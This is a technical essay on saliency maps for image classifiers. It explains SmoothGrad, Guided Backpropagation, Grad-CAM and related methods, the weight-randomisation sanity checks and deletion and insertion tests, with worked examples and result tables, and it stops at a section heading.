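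Squaring the gradients before averaging them stops the ripples from cancelling. For the triangular-wave function, the squared slopes of 25 and 9 average 17, while the square of the trend's slope is 1. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 4 instead of 1. Neither result is the gradient of the smoothed model. Mehrpanah and colleagues treat the squared version as a band-pass filter too, but the triangular wave appears to be a counterexample, since adding more noise never lowers the average of 17. Still, their ResNet-50 pictures show that squared maps change considerably with the noise level, whatever the reason.

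### A dispute over what the average computes

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, disputed the idea that SmoothGrad smooths anything. They expanded the average as a Taylor series, which describes a function near a point by its derivatives there. For a single pixel and the raw gradient M, the series is

M̂ = M + (σ²/2)·M″ + (σ⁴/8)·M⁗ + …

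The odd terms vanish because the noise is symmetric. Seo and colleagues found the raw gradient and higher derivatives in this formula but no smoothing term, and concluded that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth".

The formula is right for smooth functions, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If M = cos(ωt), then M″ is −ω²·cos(ωt) and M⁗ is ω⁴·cos(ωt). The series becomes

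cos(ωt) · (1 − σ²ω²/2 + σ⁴ω⁴/8 − …) = cos(ωt) · exp(−σ²ω²/2)

which is the factor from the table. The higher derivatives do the smoothing. Seo and colleagues are right only in the sense that SmoothGrad leaves the original network and its gradient as they were.

Their approach also fits ReLU networks badly, because it requires a score that can be differentiated many times. They justify it by noting that networks can approximate any smooth function, but the approximation's derivatives may still behave quite differently from the function's. In the triangular-wave function, every higher derivative is zero except at the corners, where none exists. So at the first pixel the series would stop after M and give 5, while SmoothGrad gives about 1.

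Seo and colleagues' result for VarGrad, which shows the variance of the noisy maps instead of their average, is more convincing. They found that VarGrad doesn't depend on the raw gradient. For example, a pixel that adds 100 times its brightness to the score has the same derivative in every noisy copy, so its variance is zero and VarGrad shows it as black. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, describes two other variants, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad, which add noise to the network's weights.

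### Discarding signals on the way back

Guided Backpropagation makes cleaner maps from a single image by changing how gradients pass back through each ReLU. Let a be a ReLU's output and R the gradient that arrives at it from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation passes R on only if a is positive. Guided Backpropagation also requires R to be positive. RectGrad, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2019, passes R on only if the product a·R exceeds a threshold τ. They set τ separately for each layer, as a percentile of that layer's products.

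Four ReLUs show the difference. Here, RectGrad keeps the top quarter of the products.

| a | R | a·R | Ordinary | Guided Backpropagation | RectGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules remove speckle because fewer signals reach the pixels, and the remaining ones have the same sign at each ReLU. They also remove information about the score. For example, if S = 3·max(0, x1) − 2·max(0, x2) and both pixels are bright, the raw gradient is (3, −2), but Guided Backpropagation gives (3, 0). This makes x2 look irrelevant, although brightening it by 0.1 would lower the score by 0.2.

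Smilkov and colleagues found Guided Backpropagation's maps the sharpest of the four methods they compared, but the method tended to fail on images with a uniform background. SmoothGrad helped most on those images. They also subtracted one class's map from the other's for photographs with two recognisable objects, such as a cat and a dog, and Guided Backpropagation seemed to separate the objects worst. Kim and colleagues cite a proof that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image regardless of the network's decision, which would explain both the sharp edges and the poor separation.

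RectGrad is meant to avoid this, but its maps depend largely on the threshold. Kim and colleagues set the threshold at different percentiles for photographs of a cabbage butterfly. Between the 20th and 80th percentiles, the maps hardly changed, probably because most ReLU outputs are zero, which kept the threshold near zero. With a threshold of exactly zero, RectGrad is equivalent to Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the image, with negative results removed. Between the 80th and 90th percentiles, the maps showed the butterfly along with flowers or grass. Above the 95th, they narrowed to the spots on its wings.

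Kim and colleagues suggest that the spots may have influenced the decision most. But a rule that discards more than 95% of the products in every layer will produce a sparse map even if the network combines thousands of weak cues, so the black background isn't evidence that the network ignored the grass. The standard version of RectGrad also multiplies the result by the pixel values, which hides black pixels for the reason given in the previous section.

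### Regions instead of pixels

Grad-CAM avoids most of the speckle by stopping the backward pass at a late convolutional layer. Such a layer holds many feature maps, small grids that each record where one learned feature occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid A_k to get a weight α_k, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative results to zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σ_k α_k·A_k)

Suppose Grad-CAM combines two feature maps, each a two-by-two grid. The first has the values 3 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, with a weight of 0.5. The second has a 2 in the top right cell and zeros elsewhere, with a weight of −1. Their weighted sum has 1.5 and −2 in the top row and 0.5 and 0 in the bottom row. Grad-CAM replaces the −2 with 0 and stretches the grid to the size of the photograph.

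In a ResNet-50 with an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last grid has 7 by 7 cells, each spanning 32 by 32 pixels. Grad-CAM stops the gradient at this grid, so it avoids the early pooling and striding that produce grid patterns in raw maps. But a dark pixel on the gazelle's ear and its bright neighbours get almost the same colour, because they usually share a cell and the software interpolates between cells. Grad-CAM can therefore suggest that the head matters more than the grass, but it can't show which individual pixels matter.

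### How far a clean map departs from the raw one

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah and colleagues tried to measure what these methods change. They treat each cleaned-up map as the gradient of a surrogate, a smoother stand-in for the network. The explanation gap is the squared difference between the surrogate's gradient and the network's, summed over the data. Because the surrogate is usually implicit, they estimate the gap from how much the method changes expected frequency, their measure of how speckled a map is.

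The table gives their results for two small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, one with ordinary ReLUs and one with rounded ReLUs. All values are scaled by 10⁴, and small discrepancies come from rounding.

| Method | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: gap | Rounded: expected frequency | Rounded: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
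| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowers expected frequency by about a quarter and has the largest gap of the methods shown. The network with rounded ReLUs has a cleaner raw map, and smoothing hardly changes it. SmoothGrad also has little effect on the two larger networks trained on ImageNet, with a gap of 0.017 for the ResNet-50 and 0.001 for the vision transformer.

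The gap that Mehrpanah and colleagues propose as a measure of faithfulness actually measures distance from the raw gradient. The raw gradient therefore scores zero by definition, and would do so even if its map highlighted an uninformative block, as in the BlockMNIST experiment. In the triangular-wave example, a method that recovered the trend perfectly would be penalized, because the raw slopes of 5 and −3 are both 4 away from the correct slope of 1.

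The estimate by expected frequency can also miss large differences, because very different maps can share one value. The example map from the second section, with its power at frequencies 10 and 100, has an expected frequency of 19, and so does a map with all its power at 19, so the estimated gap between them would be zero. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM have almost equal values in the table, although the first highlights fine edges and the second highlights whole regions. The measure is also unaffected by shifts and rotations, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. But this means the estimated gap could stay at zero even if the highlight moved from the gazelle to the grass.

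A large gap is still a useful warning that the method has changed the map a lot, but it doesn't show whether the change removed an artefact or something the network uses.

### The case for a local average

A derivative at a point predicts the effect of an infinitely small change, but real changes to a photograph are larger. In the triangular-wave example, brightening either pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1. The raw gradient predicts a rise of 0.5 for the first pixel and a fall of 0.3 for the second, while the local average predicts a rise of 0.1 for both. Smilkov and colleagues argued on these grounds that when derivatives fluctuate quickly, a local average is more meaningful than the gradient at a single point.

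Suppose we add Gaussian noise of size σ to copies of an image and want to predict each copy's score from a weighted sum of its pixel changes, plus a constant. By Stein's lemma, the weights with the smallest average squared error are exactly the SmoothGrad values. So if the changes we care about look like this noise, no other map gives better linear predictions.

SmoothGrad changes every pixel independently, but in realistic changes, such as a gazelle turning its head or a cloud covering the sun, neighbouring pixels usually change together. Noise at 20% may also push the image so far from the training data that the network stops recognising it, and the averaged gradient then describes the network's behaviour on unrecognisable images. It is plausible that SmoothGrad predicts the effect of realistic changes better than the raw gradient, but Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye and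 didn't test this. A simple precaution is to check that the network still gives most of the noisy copies the same label.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, argue for smoothing on different grounds, that it makes maps depend less on the particular images used for training. They trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and found that, for the same photograph, the networks' SmoothGrad maps resembled each other more than their raw maps did. They also proved an upper limit on how much a map can depend on individual training images, and this limit falls as the noise level σ grows. But their limit on how far the smoothed map can be from the raw one rises in proportion to σ.

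They conclude that the right amount of smoothing depends on the purpose. Someone debugging one network's mistake needs a map that accurately reflects that network, including its quirks, while someone using networks to find signs of a disease in scans needs patterns that would reappear if the networks were trained on different data. This distinction is sensible, but agreement between networks doesn't make a pattern real, since two networks can learn to rely on the same watermark. Stability isn't enough either, because an all-black map would be perfectly stable without showing which pixels matter.

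### Wavelets

Averaging over noisy copies is only one way to cancel fluctuations. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), which replaces pixels with wavelet coefficients. Each coefficient measures how strongly a small pattern, such as a horizontal edge of a certain size, appears at one place in the image. WAM computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each coefficient. It can also average these derivatives over noisy copies, or along a path from a baseline as Integrated Gradients does.

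For example, two pixels can be written as x1 = m + d and x2 = m − d, where m is their average and d is half their difference. If the pixels' derivatives are 5 and −3, as in the triangular-wave example, the derivative is 5 + (−3) = 2 for m and 5 − (−3) = 8 for d. The 2 matches the trend, because brightening both pixels by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2. The speckle remains in d, the fine detail, where a reader can look at it separately.

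Kasmi and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an EfficientNet, a convolutional network. The insertion score measures the class probability as the highest-ranked features are added back to a baseline image, and higher is better. The deletion score measures it as those features are removed, and lower is better.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.148 | 0.140 |
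| SmoothGrad | 0.129 | 0.119 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.364 | 0.303 |
| WAM, averaged over noisy copies | 0.419 | 0.097 |
| WAM, averaged along a path | 0.447 | 0.049 |

SmoothGrad scores slightly better than the raw gradient on deletion and slightly worse on insertion, so these results give little reason to prefer it. WAM scores best on both, well ahead of the other pixel-level methods. Part of that lead may come from its choice of features, since restoring one coarse wavelet brings back a whole patch of the image, while restoring scattered pixels produces an image that doesn't look like a photograph.

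Kasmi and colleagues also used WAM to compare an ordinary ResNet with three adversarially trained ones, and found that the ordinary network relied more on fine scales. If that is right, some of the fine detail in an ordinary network's maps reflects how the network works, and smoothing it away would make the networks look more alike than they are.

### Vision transformers

SmoothGrad does little for vision transformers. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, propose a method designed for them. They write each layer as a matrix that depends on the input and then multiplies it, plus a constant:

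F(X) = L(X)·X + B

By the product rule, the layer's derivative has two parts. One is L(X) itself, the weights the layer applies to this image. The other comes from how L(X) changes with the image, and it can fluctuate a lot even when L(X) is almost constant. For example, if the input is a single number x and L(x) = 1 + 0.01·sin(1000x), the weight always lies between 0.99 and 1.01, but near x = 0.5 tiny changes to x can swing the second part between about −5 and 5.

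DAVE drops the second part in every layer. It then rotates the image by up to 20 degrees either way, adds faint noise, computes the combined weights and rotates the result back. It does this 50 times and averages the results. This suppresses the grid that comes from cutting the image into patches, because the grid stays fixed while the object turns. Finally, DAVE multiplies each averaged weight by the pixel's value.

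Wróbel and colleagues measured how often the strongest point of a map fell on the labelled object in ImageNet photographs. The table gives the percentages for four transformers.

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × value | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| Best earlier method | 58.4 | 55.5 | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

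SmoothGrad was never more than 1.6 points better than gradient times value. DAVE did best on all four networks. On a second measure, the share of the map's total strength inside the object's box, DAVE came first on three of the four networks but lost on ViT-B, 78.6% to 80.8%. The class probability also fell least when Wróbel and colleagues removed the pixels that DAVE ranked lowest.

A map can highlight the object without showing what the network used. If a classifier recognises ships by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and score lower on a test that rewards landing on the ship. DAVE also drops a part of the derivative that includes real effects. In a transformer, for example, a pixel can change the prediction by redirecting attention, the mechanism that determines which patches the network combines. Wróbel and colleagues say they drop this part because they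 want to explain the weights applied to this image, not the prediction's sensitivity to tiny changes. Changing a pixel that is dark in a DAVE map may therefore still alter the prediction.

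## Do the maps depend on what the model has learned?

A classifier with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that explains a trained classifier should change when its weights are randomised. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two randomisation tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They found that some popular methods give almost the same map for a trained network and a random one. The raw gradient passed, even though its maps are speckled. Later work showed that noisy maps pass almost automatically, so a pass is limited evidence that a map explains the classifier.

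### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

The weight test starts with a trained network and its map for one image. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and recomputed the map. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others, to find out which layers each map depends on. If the score is a linear function of the pixels, its gradient is its weights, so changing the weights always changes the map.

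They ran this test on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, in 17 steps, and on small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

The label test uses a network fully trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST training images, so that a handwritten seven might be labelled a two, and trained networks until they gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the images. Because the labels were now unrelated to the images, the networks could only do this by memorising them, and they did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. If a method gives the same map in both cases, the map can't show how images relate to labels. They give the example of CT scans, where a map that stays the same when the diagnoses are randomly assigned can't explain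 the diagnosis.

### Four measures of similarity

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each pixel's value with its rank in the map and correlates the two sets of ranks. The correlation is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it with both signed and absolute values, which can give opposite results. For example, the three-pixel network from the first section has the raw gradient (6, −3, 1.5). Suppose scrambling its weights changes this to (−5, 2, −1). Ranked by absolute value, the pixels are in the order x1, x2, x3 in both maps, so the correlation is 1. Ranked by signed value, the order in one map is the reverse of the order in the other, so the correlation is −1.

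The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window over both maps and compares the patches A and B that it covers:

SSIM = (2μ_A·μ_B + C1)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C1) · (2σ_AB + C2)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C2)

Here μ is a patch's average, σ² its variance and σ_AB the covariance of the two patches. The constants C1 and C2 keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. A fourth measure is the correlation between the two maps' edge directions, recorded in cells of 16 by 16 pixels.

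Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise to see how unrelated maps score. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly positive value means two maps share some structure.

### Which methods passed

The raw gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back to the pixels, hardly changed in the weight test, even with every weight replaced. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM heatmap, hardly changed either. For example, on a network that estimates a child's age from a hand X-ray, Guided Backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps before and after the researchers replaced all the weights with random ones. In the label test, the Guided Backpropagation maps did change, but they still marked most of the digit as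 positive evidence.

Although Grad-CAM passed, its maps stayed about as close to the originals by SSIM as those of the two guided methods. SSIM itself may explain this. If two patches are both almost flat, their variances and covariance are close to zero, so the second factor of the formula is about C2/C2 = 1. Grad-CAM's smooth heatmaps contain many such patches.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient times value, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the maps after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

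### Why the outline survives

Both methods multiply something that depends on the network by the pixel values, which don't depend on it. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white strokes with value 1, the rest are black with value 0, and we multiply the image separately by two unrelated sets of random numbers. The black pixels are zero in both products and the white ones are not, so the rank correlation of absolute values is about 0.98. The signs of the white pixels are unrelated, so the signed correlation is 0. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment, with random vectors in place of gradients, and found that the image dominated the product, especially when most of its pixels were black.

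Integrated Gradients' result on the weight test therefore depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs. Sundararajan and Taly objected in 2018 that the method passes if the signs are kept, according to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022).

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested the explanation by computing Integrated Gradients without the multiplier, which leaves the average gradient along the path from the baseline. On an Inception network, these maps looked random from the third layer of randomisation onwards, while the standard version kept the outline. The SSIM without the multiplier was almost half of that with it. The rank correlation fell close to zero after the first step in both versions. The averages cover only ten images,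 but the result is consistent with the arithmetic. Integrated Gradients does respond to the weights, but a viewer who judges by the outline can't see this. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise computing such maps with and without the multiplier.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness using only the image, with no model or labels. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of Inception v3 and found some of the maps strikingly similar to it, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. When they blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and recomputed the maps, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced much the same maps as before.

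They warn that this similarity invites confirmation bias. The edges in a photograph of a bird include the bird's outline, so a viewer who sees that outline in the map may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

Convolution alone can produce such tracings. For example, a network could slide one filter along a row of pixels, apply a ReLU to each output and add up the results. Here the filter has untrained weights and computes −2 times the left neighbour plus 1 times the right neighbour. The row changes from dark to bright in the middle, and its brightness stays constant beyond both ends of the table.

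| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| ReLU centred here | off | off | off | on | on | off | off | off |
| Raw gradient | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In a single layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. In an area of uniform brightness, they are all in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout the area and changes only where the brightness does. Adebayo and colleagues derived this result and suggest that something similar may hold for stacked layers.

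### Recovering the image from random weights

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) offers a theory of why Guided Backpropagation fails. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary, Guided Backpropagation and the related method DeconvNet (deconvolution) partly recover the input image, and under certain conditions replacing the weights with Gaussian random numbers makes no difference.

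A network with one layer of ReLUs shows how this can happen. Let x be the image, and let ReLU number i have the input weights w_i and the output weight v_i, all drawn from bell curves centred on zero. The two maps are

raw gradient = Σ v_i·w_i, over all active ReLUs
Guided Backpropagation = Σ v_i·w_i, over active ReLUs with v_i > 0

A ReLU is active when the weighted sum w_i·x is positive, which is more likely if its weights happen to be large where the image is bright. The input weights of the active ReLUs therefore average to a faint copy of the image. For the three-pixel image (0.6, 0.3, 0.8) and weights with a standard deviation of 1, this average is (0.46, 0.23, 0.61), which is proportional to the image.

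Guided Backpropagation adds up these weights with positive factors only, so the faint copies of the image accumulate into a clear one. In the raw gradient, positive and negative factors are equally common, so the copies cancel and leave noise. For a random network, Guided Backpropagation therefore produces a recognisable picture that contains no information about the network, while the raw gradient produces speckle.

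### Tasks and models that change the verdict

A method can also fail the test because of the images used. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argued that the original experiments had confused failures caused by the method with failures caused by the images. In MNIST, for instance, a trained network responds to the digit because it has learned to, and a random network responds to it because the picture contains nothing else, so even a perfect explanation would highlight the digit for both. Yona and Greenfeld built images that combine several objects or parts of objects, so that the relevant part is only one of the things a map could mark. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues report in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) that Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test.

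This weakens the general claim that Guided Backpropagation maps don't depend on the model's weights, but it doesn't make the method reliable for ordinary photographs, where the maps hardly changed.

Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the result also depends on the network. They scrambled three object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, and rated by eye how much the maps changed, on a scale that goes up to 7. With EfficientDet-D0, all four methods they tried scored 7. With the older Faster R-CNN, Integrated Gradients scored 5 and Guided Backpropagation 1. Guided Backpropagation scored high with EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, so the method has nowhere to discard signals and amounts to the plain gradient.

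SSIM can be misleadingly high when two maps share a pattern. This happened with Faster R-CNN, where the randomised and original maps shared a checkerboard and so scored as similar, even though the grid shifted across the image. Muzellec and colleagues' untrained ResNet-50, whose gradient was about as grainy as the trained one's, suggests a similar problem. New weights change which pixels are bright, but the texture of the speckle can stay the same.

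### Noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues proved that noisy maps have an advantage under the similarity measures. Leaving aside negative covariances, SSIM is closest to zero when the covariance σ_AB is zero, as it is for two unrelated maps of random noise. They also proved this advantage for rank correlation and the squared difference between normalised maps. The squared difference reaches 2 for uncorrelated maps with an average of zero, and the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to this value in their experiments. These results agree with Adebayo and colleagues' earlier calibration, in which random noise scored almost exactly zero on every measure.

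Speckle can therefore hide a failure. Suppose a map consists of an outline that never changes, plus speckle that changes completely with the weights. Without speckle, the correlation between the maps before and after randomisation is 1. If the speckle has the same variance as the outline, the correlation drops to 0.5, and with nine times the variance it drops to 0.1. The method then appears to pass, even though the outline still doesn't depend on the weights.

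The raw gradient isn't literally random, though. Computing it twice for the same network and image gives the same map, whereas a map of random dots would change. This control rules out the worst case in Binder and colleagues' proof and confirms that the raw gradient depends on the weights, but it doesn't show how much of that dependence comes from what the network has learned. The gradient can change between two photographs that nobody could tell apart, and a quantity that sensitive will change when someone replaces the weights.

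A stricter control would be to train the same architecture twice from different random initial weights and compare the two raw maps. If they differ as much as the maps of a trained network and a random one, the test detects only that the weights are different.

### What survives when the top layers are random

Randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test, and Binder and colleagues argue that a good map should then keep some of its structure. The network is a function g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which still have their trained weights, and g is the randomised layers above. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel in a smooth lake surface, no function g applied to φ's output can respond to that pixel either, so the pixel should be dark in the map both before and after randomisation. A map that changed more would have to be less faithful, for example because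 it had added noise.

They illustrate this on VGG-16 with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which divides up the score as it passes it back through the layers. After they randomised all the layers above layer 12, the maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, while the lake and the grass stayed dark.

Strongly active features also tend to stay influential. Suppose that the inputs to a neuron fall into a group of large activations and an equally numerous group of small ones, each at most a tenth as large. Give them random weights, and suppose that the large group pushes the neuron up. The chance that the small group pushes it up at least as much is the tail of a Cauchy distribution:

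P = 1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π, with γ = √(number small / number large)

With K = 10 and γ = 1, the chance is about 3%. If there are nine times as many small activations, γ is 3 and the chance rises to about 9%. Regions that were prominent in the lower layers therefore usually stay prominent after the layers above them are randomized.

Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores across all 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, because much of the signal bypassed that layer. The network had changed only a little, so a completely different saliency map would have misrepresented it.

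These arguments are convincing for partial randomisation but explain less about a network whose weights are all random, because φ is then no longer the trained one. The strongest evidence against Guided Backpropagation, including the X-ray example, comes from fully randomised networks. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that changing the model should change the explanation. They conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, and shouldn't use the scores to rank methods that pass.

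### A failed test and a useful map

Binder and colleagues began their study because two kinds of evaluation gave conflicting results for Guided Backpropagation. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, it did worse in the weight test than the raw gradient, gradient times value and Integrated Gradients. They then ran an occlusion test, in which they replaced the 30 regions that each map ranked highest with blurred copies and measured how far the class probability fell. Averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation did clearly better on this test than the same three methods.

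Both results can be right. In a typical ImageNet photograph, the object is prominent and full of detail, so a method that traces strong features will mark much of the object whether or not its output depends on how the top layers use those features. Blurring these regions hurts the performance of almost any competent classifier. Guided Backpropagation may therefore show fairly well where the useful detail is in an ordinary photograph, but it is still a poor tool for checking whether a particular network relies on something odd, which is the purpose of debugging.

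The disagreement also doesn't show which test to trust. Binder and colleagues admit that occlusion produces implausible images, just as randomisation produces implausible networks. But occlusion at least tests the trained network that people will use.

### Attempts to repair the test

Binder and colleagues suggest measuring change only at pixels to which the unrandomised layers respond, or leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. Both repairs have to be adapted to the architecture, so the test is no longer general. They also mention randomising from the bottom up, which destroys the strongly active features first.

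Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two changes to the randomisation test that work for any architecture. One averages the maps over noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that speckle affects the score less. The other replaces the similarity measure with a comparison of the map's complexity before and after the model is completely randomised. If the map depends on what the model has learned, its complexity should rise. A map of random dots would be equally complex before and after, so its noise would not improve its score.

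Each repair has a drawback for anyone interested in raw maps. Averaging first means the test examines a smoothed map, which can differ considerably from the raw one. A raw gradient map that is already very complex cannot become much more complex, even if every pixel in it depends on the learned weights.

### What a pass means for speckle

If a saliency map stays the same when all the weights change, and the new weights change what the network computes, the map can't be faithful to the model. A faithful map must therefore pass this test, but passing is far from enough to show that a map is faithful, because the speckle that makes a raw map hard to read also makes the test easy to pass. In Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST experiment, the raw gradient of an accurate network highlighted a block that had no bearing on the class. That gradient would still change with new weights, but the highlighted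 block would still be uninformative.

The test also compares whole maps, so its result doesn't show whether a particular pixel matters. A bright pixel on the gazelle's ear may turn dark after randomisation because the network had learned to use ears, or just because randomisation changes every derivative in the map.

### How papers use the test in 2026

Recent papers run the weight test as one check among several. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, cite Binder and colleagues' criticisms and treat the test as a complementary diagnostic. They split a trained ReLU network into two networks with non-negative weights, whose difference equals the original score, and compute maps from these. SplitGrad and SplitLRP are two of their methods. For the test, they randomise the last three layers of a VGG-16. The table shows how similar the maps after randomisation were to those before,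 with ranges where they tried several settings.

| Method | Edge directions | Rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Gradient × value | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitGrad | 0.677–0.795 | 0.149–0.711 | 0.091–0.306 |
| SplitLRP | 0.994–0.998 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.446–0.562 |

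Deconvolution maps barely changed on the first two measures, as we would expect from the theory of image recovery. Judged by SSIM alone, however, deconvolution would seem to depend on the weights more than gradient times value does. Zimmermann and Loho acknowledge that SplitLRP is insensitive to the randomised layers. They also claim that SplitGrad and a related method, SplitCAM, show much lower similarity than all the baselines, but their numbers support this only for SSIM, and the raw gradient changed far more when measured by edge directions.

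The raw gradient's rank correlation of 0.416 looks surprisingly high next to the 0.082 for gradient times value. This is probably because the experiment used Captum's default settings, which remove the sign from the raw gradient but keep it for gradient times value. If so, the two numbers measure different things, which was also the problem with Integrated Gradients in 2018.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, randomised the weights of ten randomly chosen layers and measured degradation as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after. Degradation was moderate to high for all five methods, including the raw gradient. It was higher for a ResNet-101 than for a ResNet-18 with every method except Grad-CAM, even though ten layers are more than half of the smaller network and only about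 a tenth of the larger one. They interpreted greater degradation as greater dependence on learned weights. Noisier gradients in the deeper network would produce the same results, an ambiguity that Binder and colleagues warned about.

Passing the test does not guarantee that a map's strongest pixels lie on the object. In the same study, Cedro and Chlebus ran the test on photographs of cats and dogs, and also measured where the strongest pixels fell. For each photograph, they selected as many of the map's strongest pixels as there were pixels in the animal. In the raw gradient maps, 32% to 37% of the selected pixels lay on the animal, depending on the network. The animal covers about 30% of the average photograph, so pixels picked at random would have landed on it nearly as often.

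## Does the prediction change when the marked pixels are removed?

If a map marks the pixels a classifier relies on, removing those pixels should change the prediction. Removal tests score a map by replacing pixels in the order the map ranks them and rerunning the network. However, the prediction may change simply because an image with missing pixels is unlike the training data, and speckled maps produce some of the most unusual images.

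### Deletion and insertion curves

The two standard tests, deletion and insertion, sort the pixels from strongest to weakest. In the deletion test, as Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues define it in *Learn to Rank* (2026), the tester replaces the pixels one by one in that order with a reference value such as black, and records the class probability after each replacement. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The score for each test is the average of the recorded probabilities, also called the area under the curve. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

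Suppose an image has four white pixels, and the probability of "gazelle" is

P = 0.05 + 0.5·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.1·x3

The fourth pixel has no effect. The intact image has a probability of 0.95, and an all-black one 0.05.

| Test and ranking | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, x1 first | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| Deletion, x4 first | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
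| Insertion, x1 first | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.825 |
| Insertion, x4 first | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Both tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so the map's brightness and scaling don't affect the result. Restoring the strongest pixels first produces the same images as removing the weakest first, in reverse order. Insertion therefore measures the network's output when the weakest pixels are missing, while deletion measures it when the strongest are missing.

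### Damage from the holes

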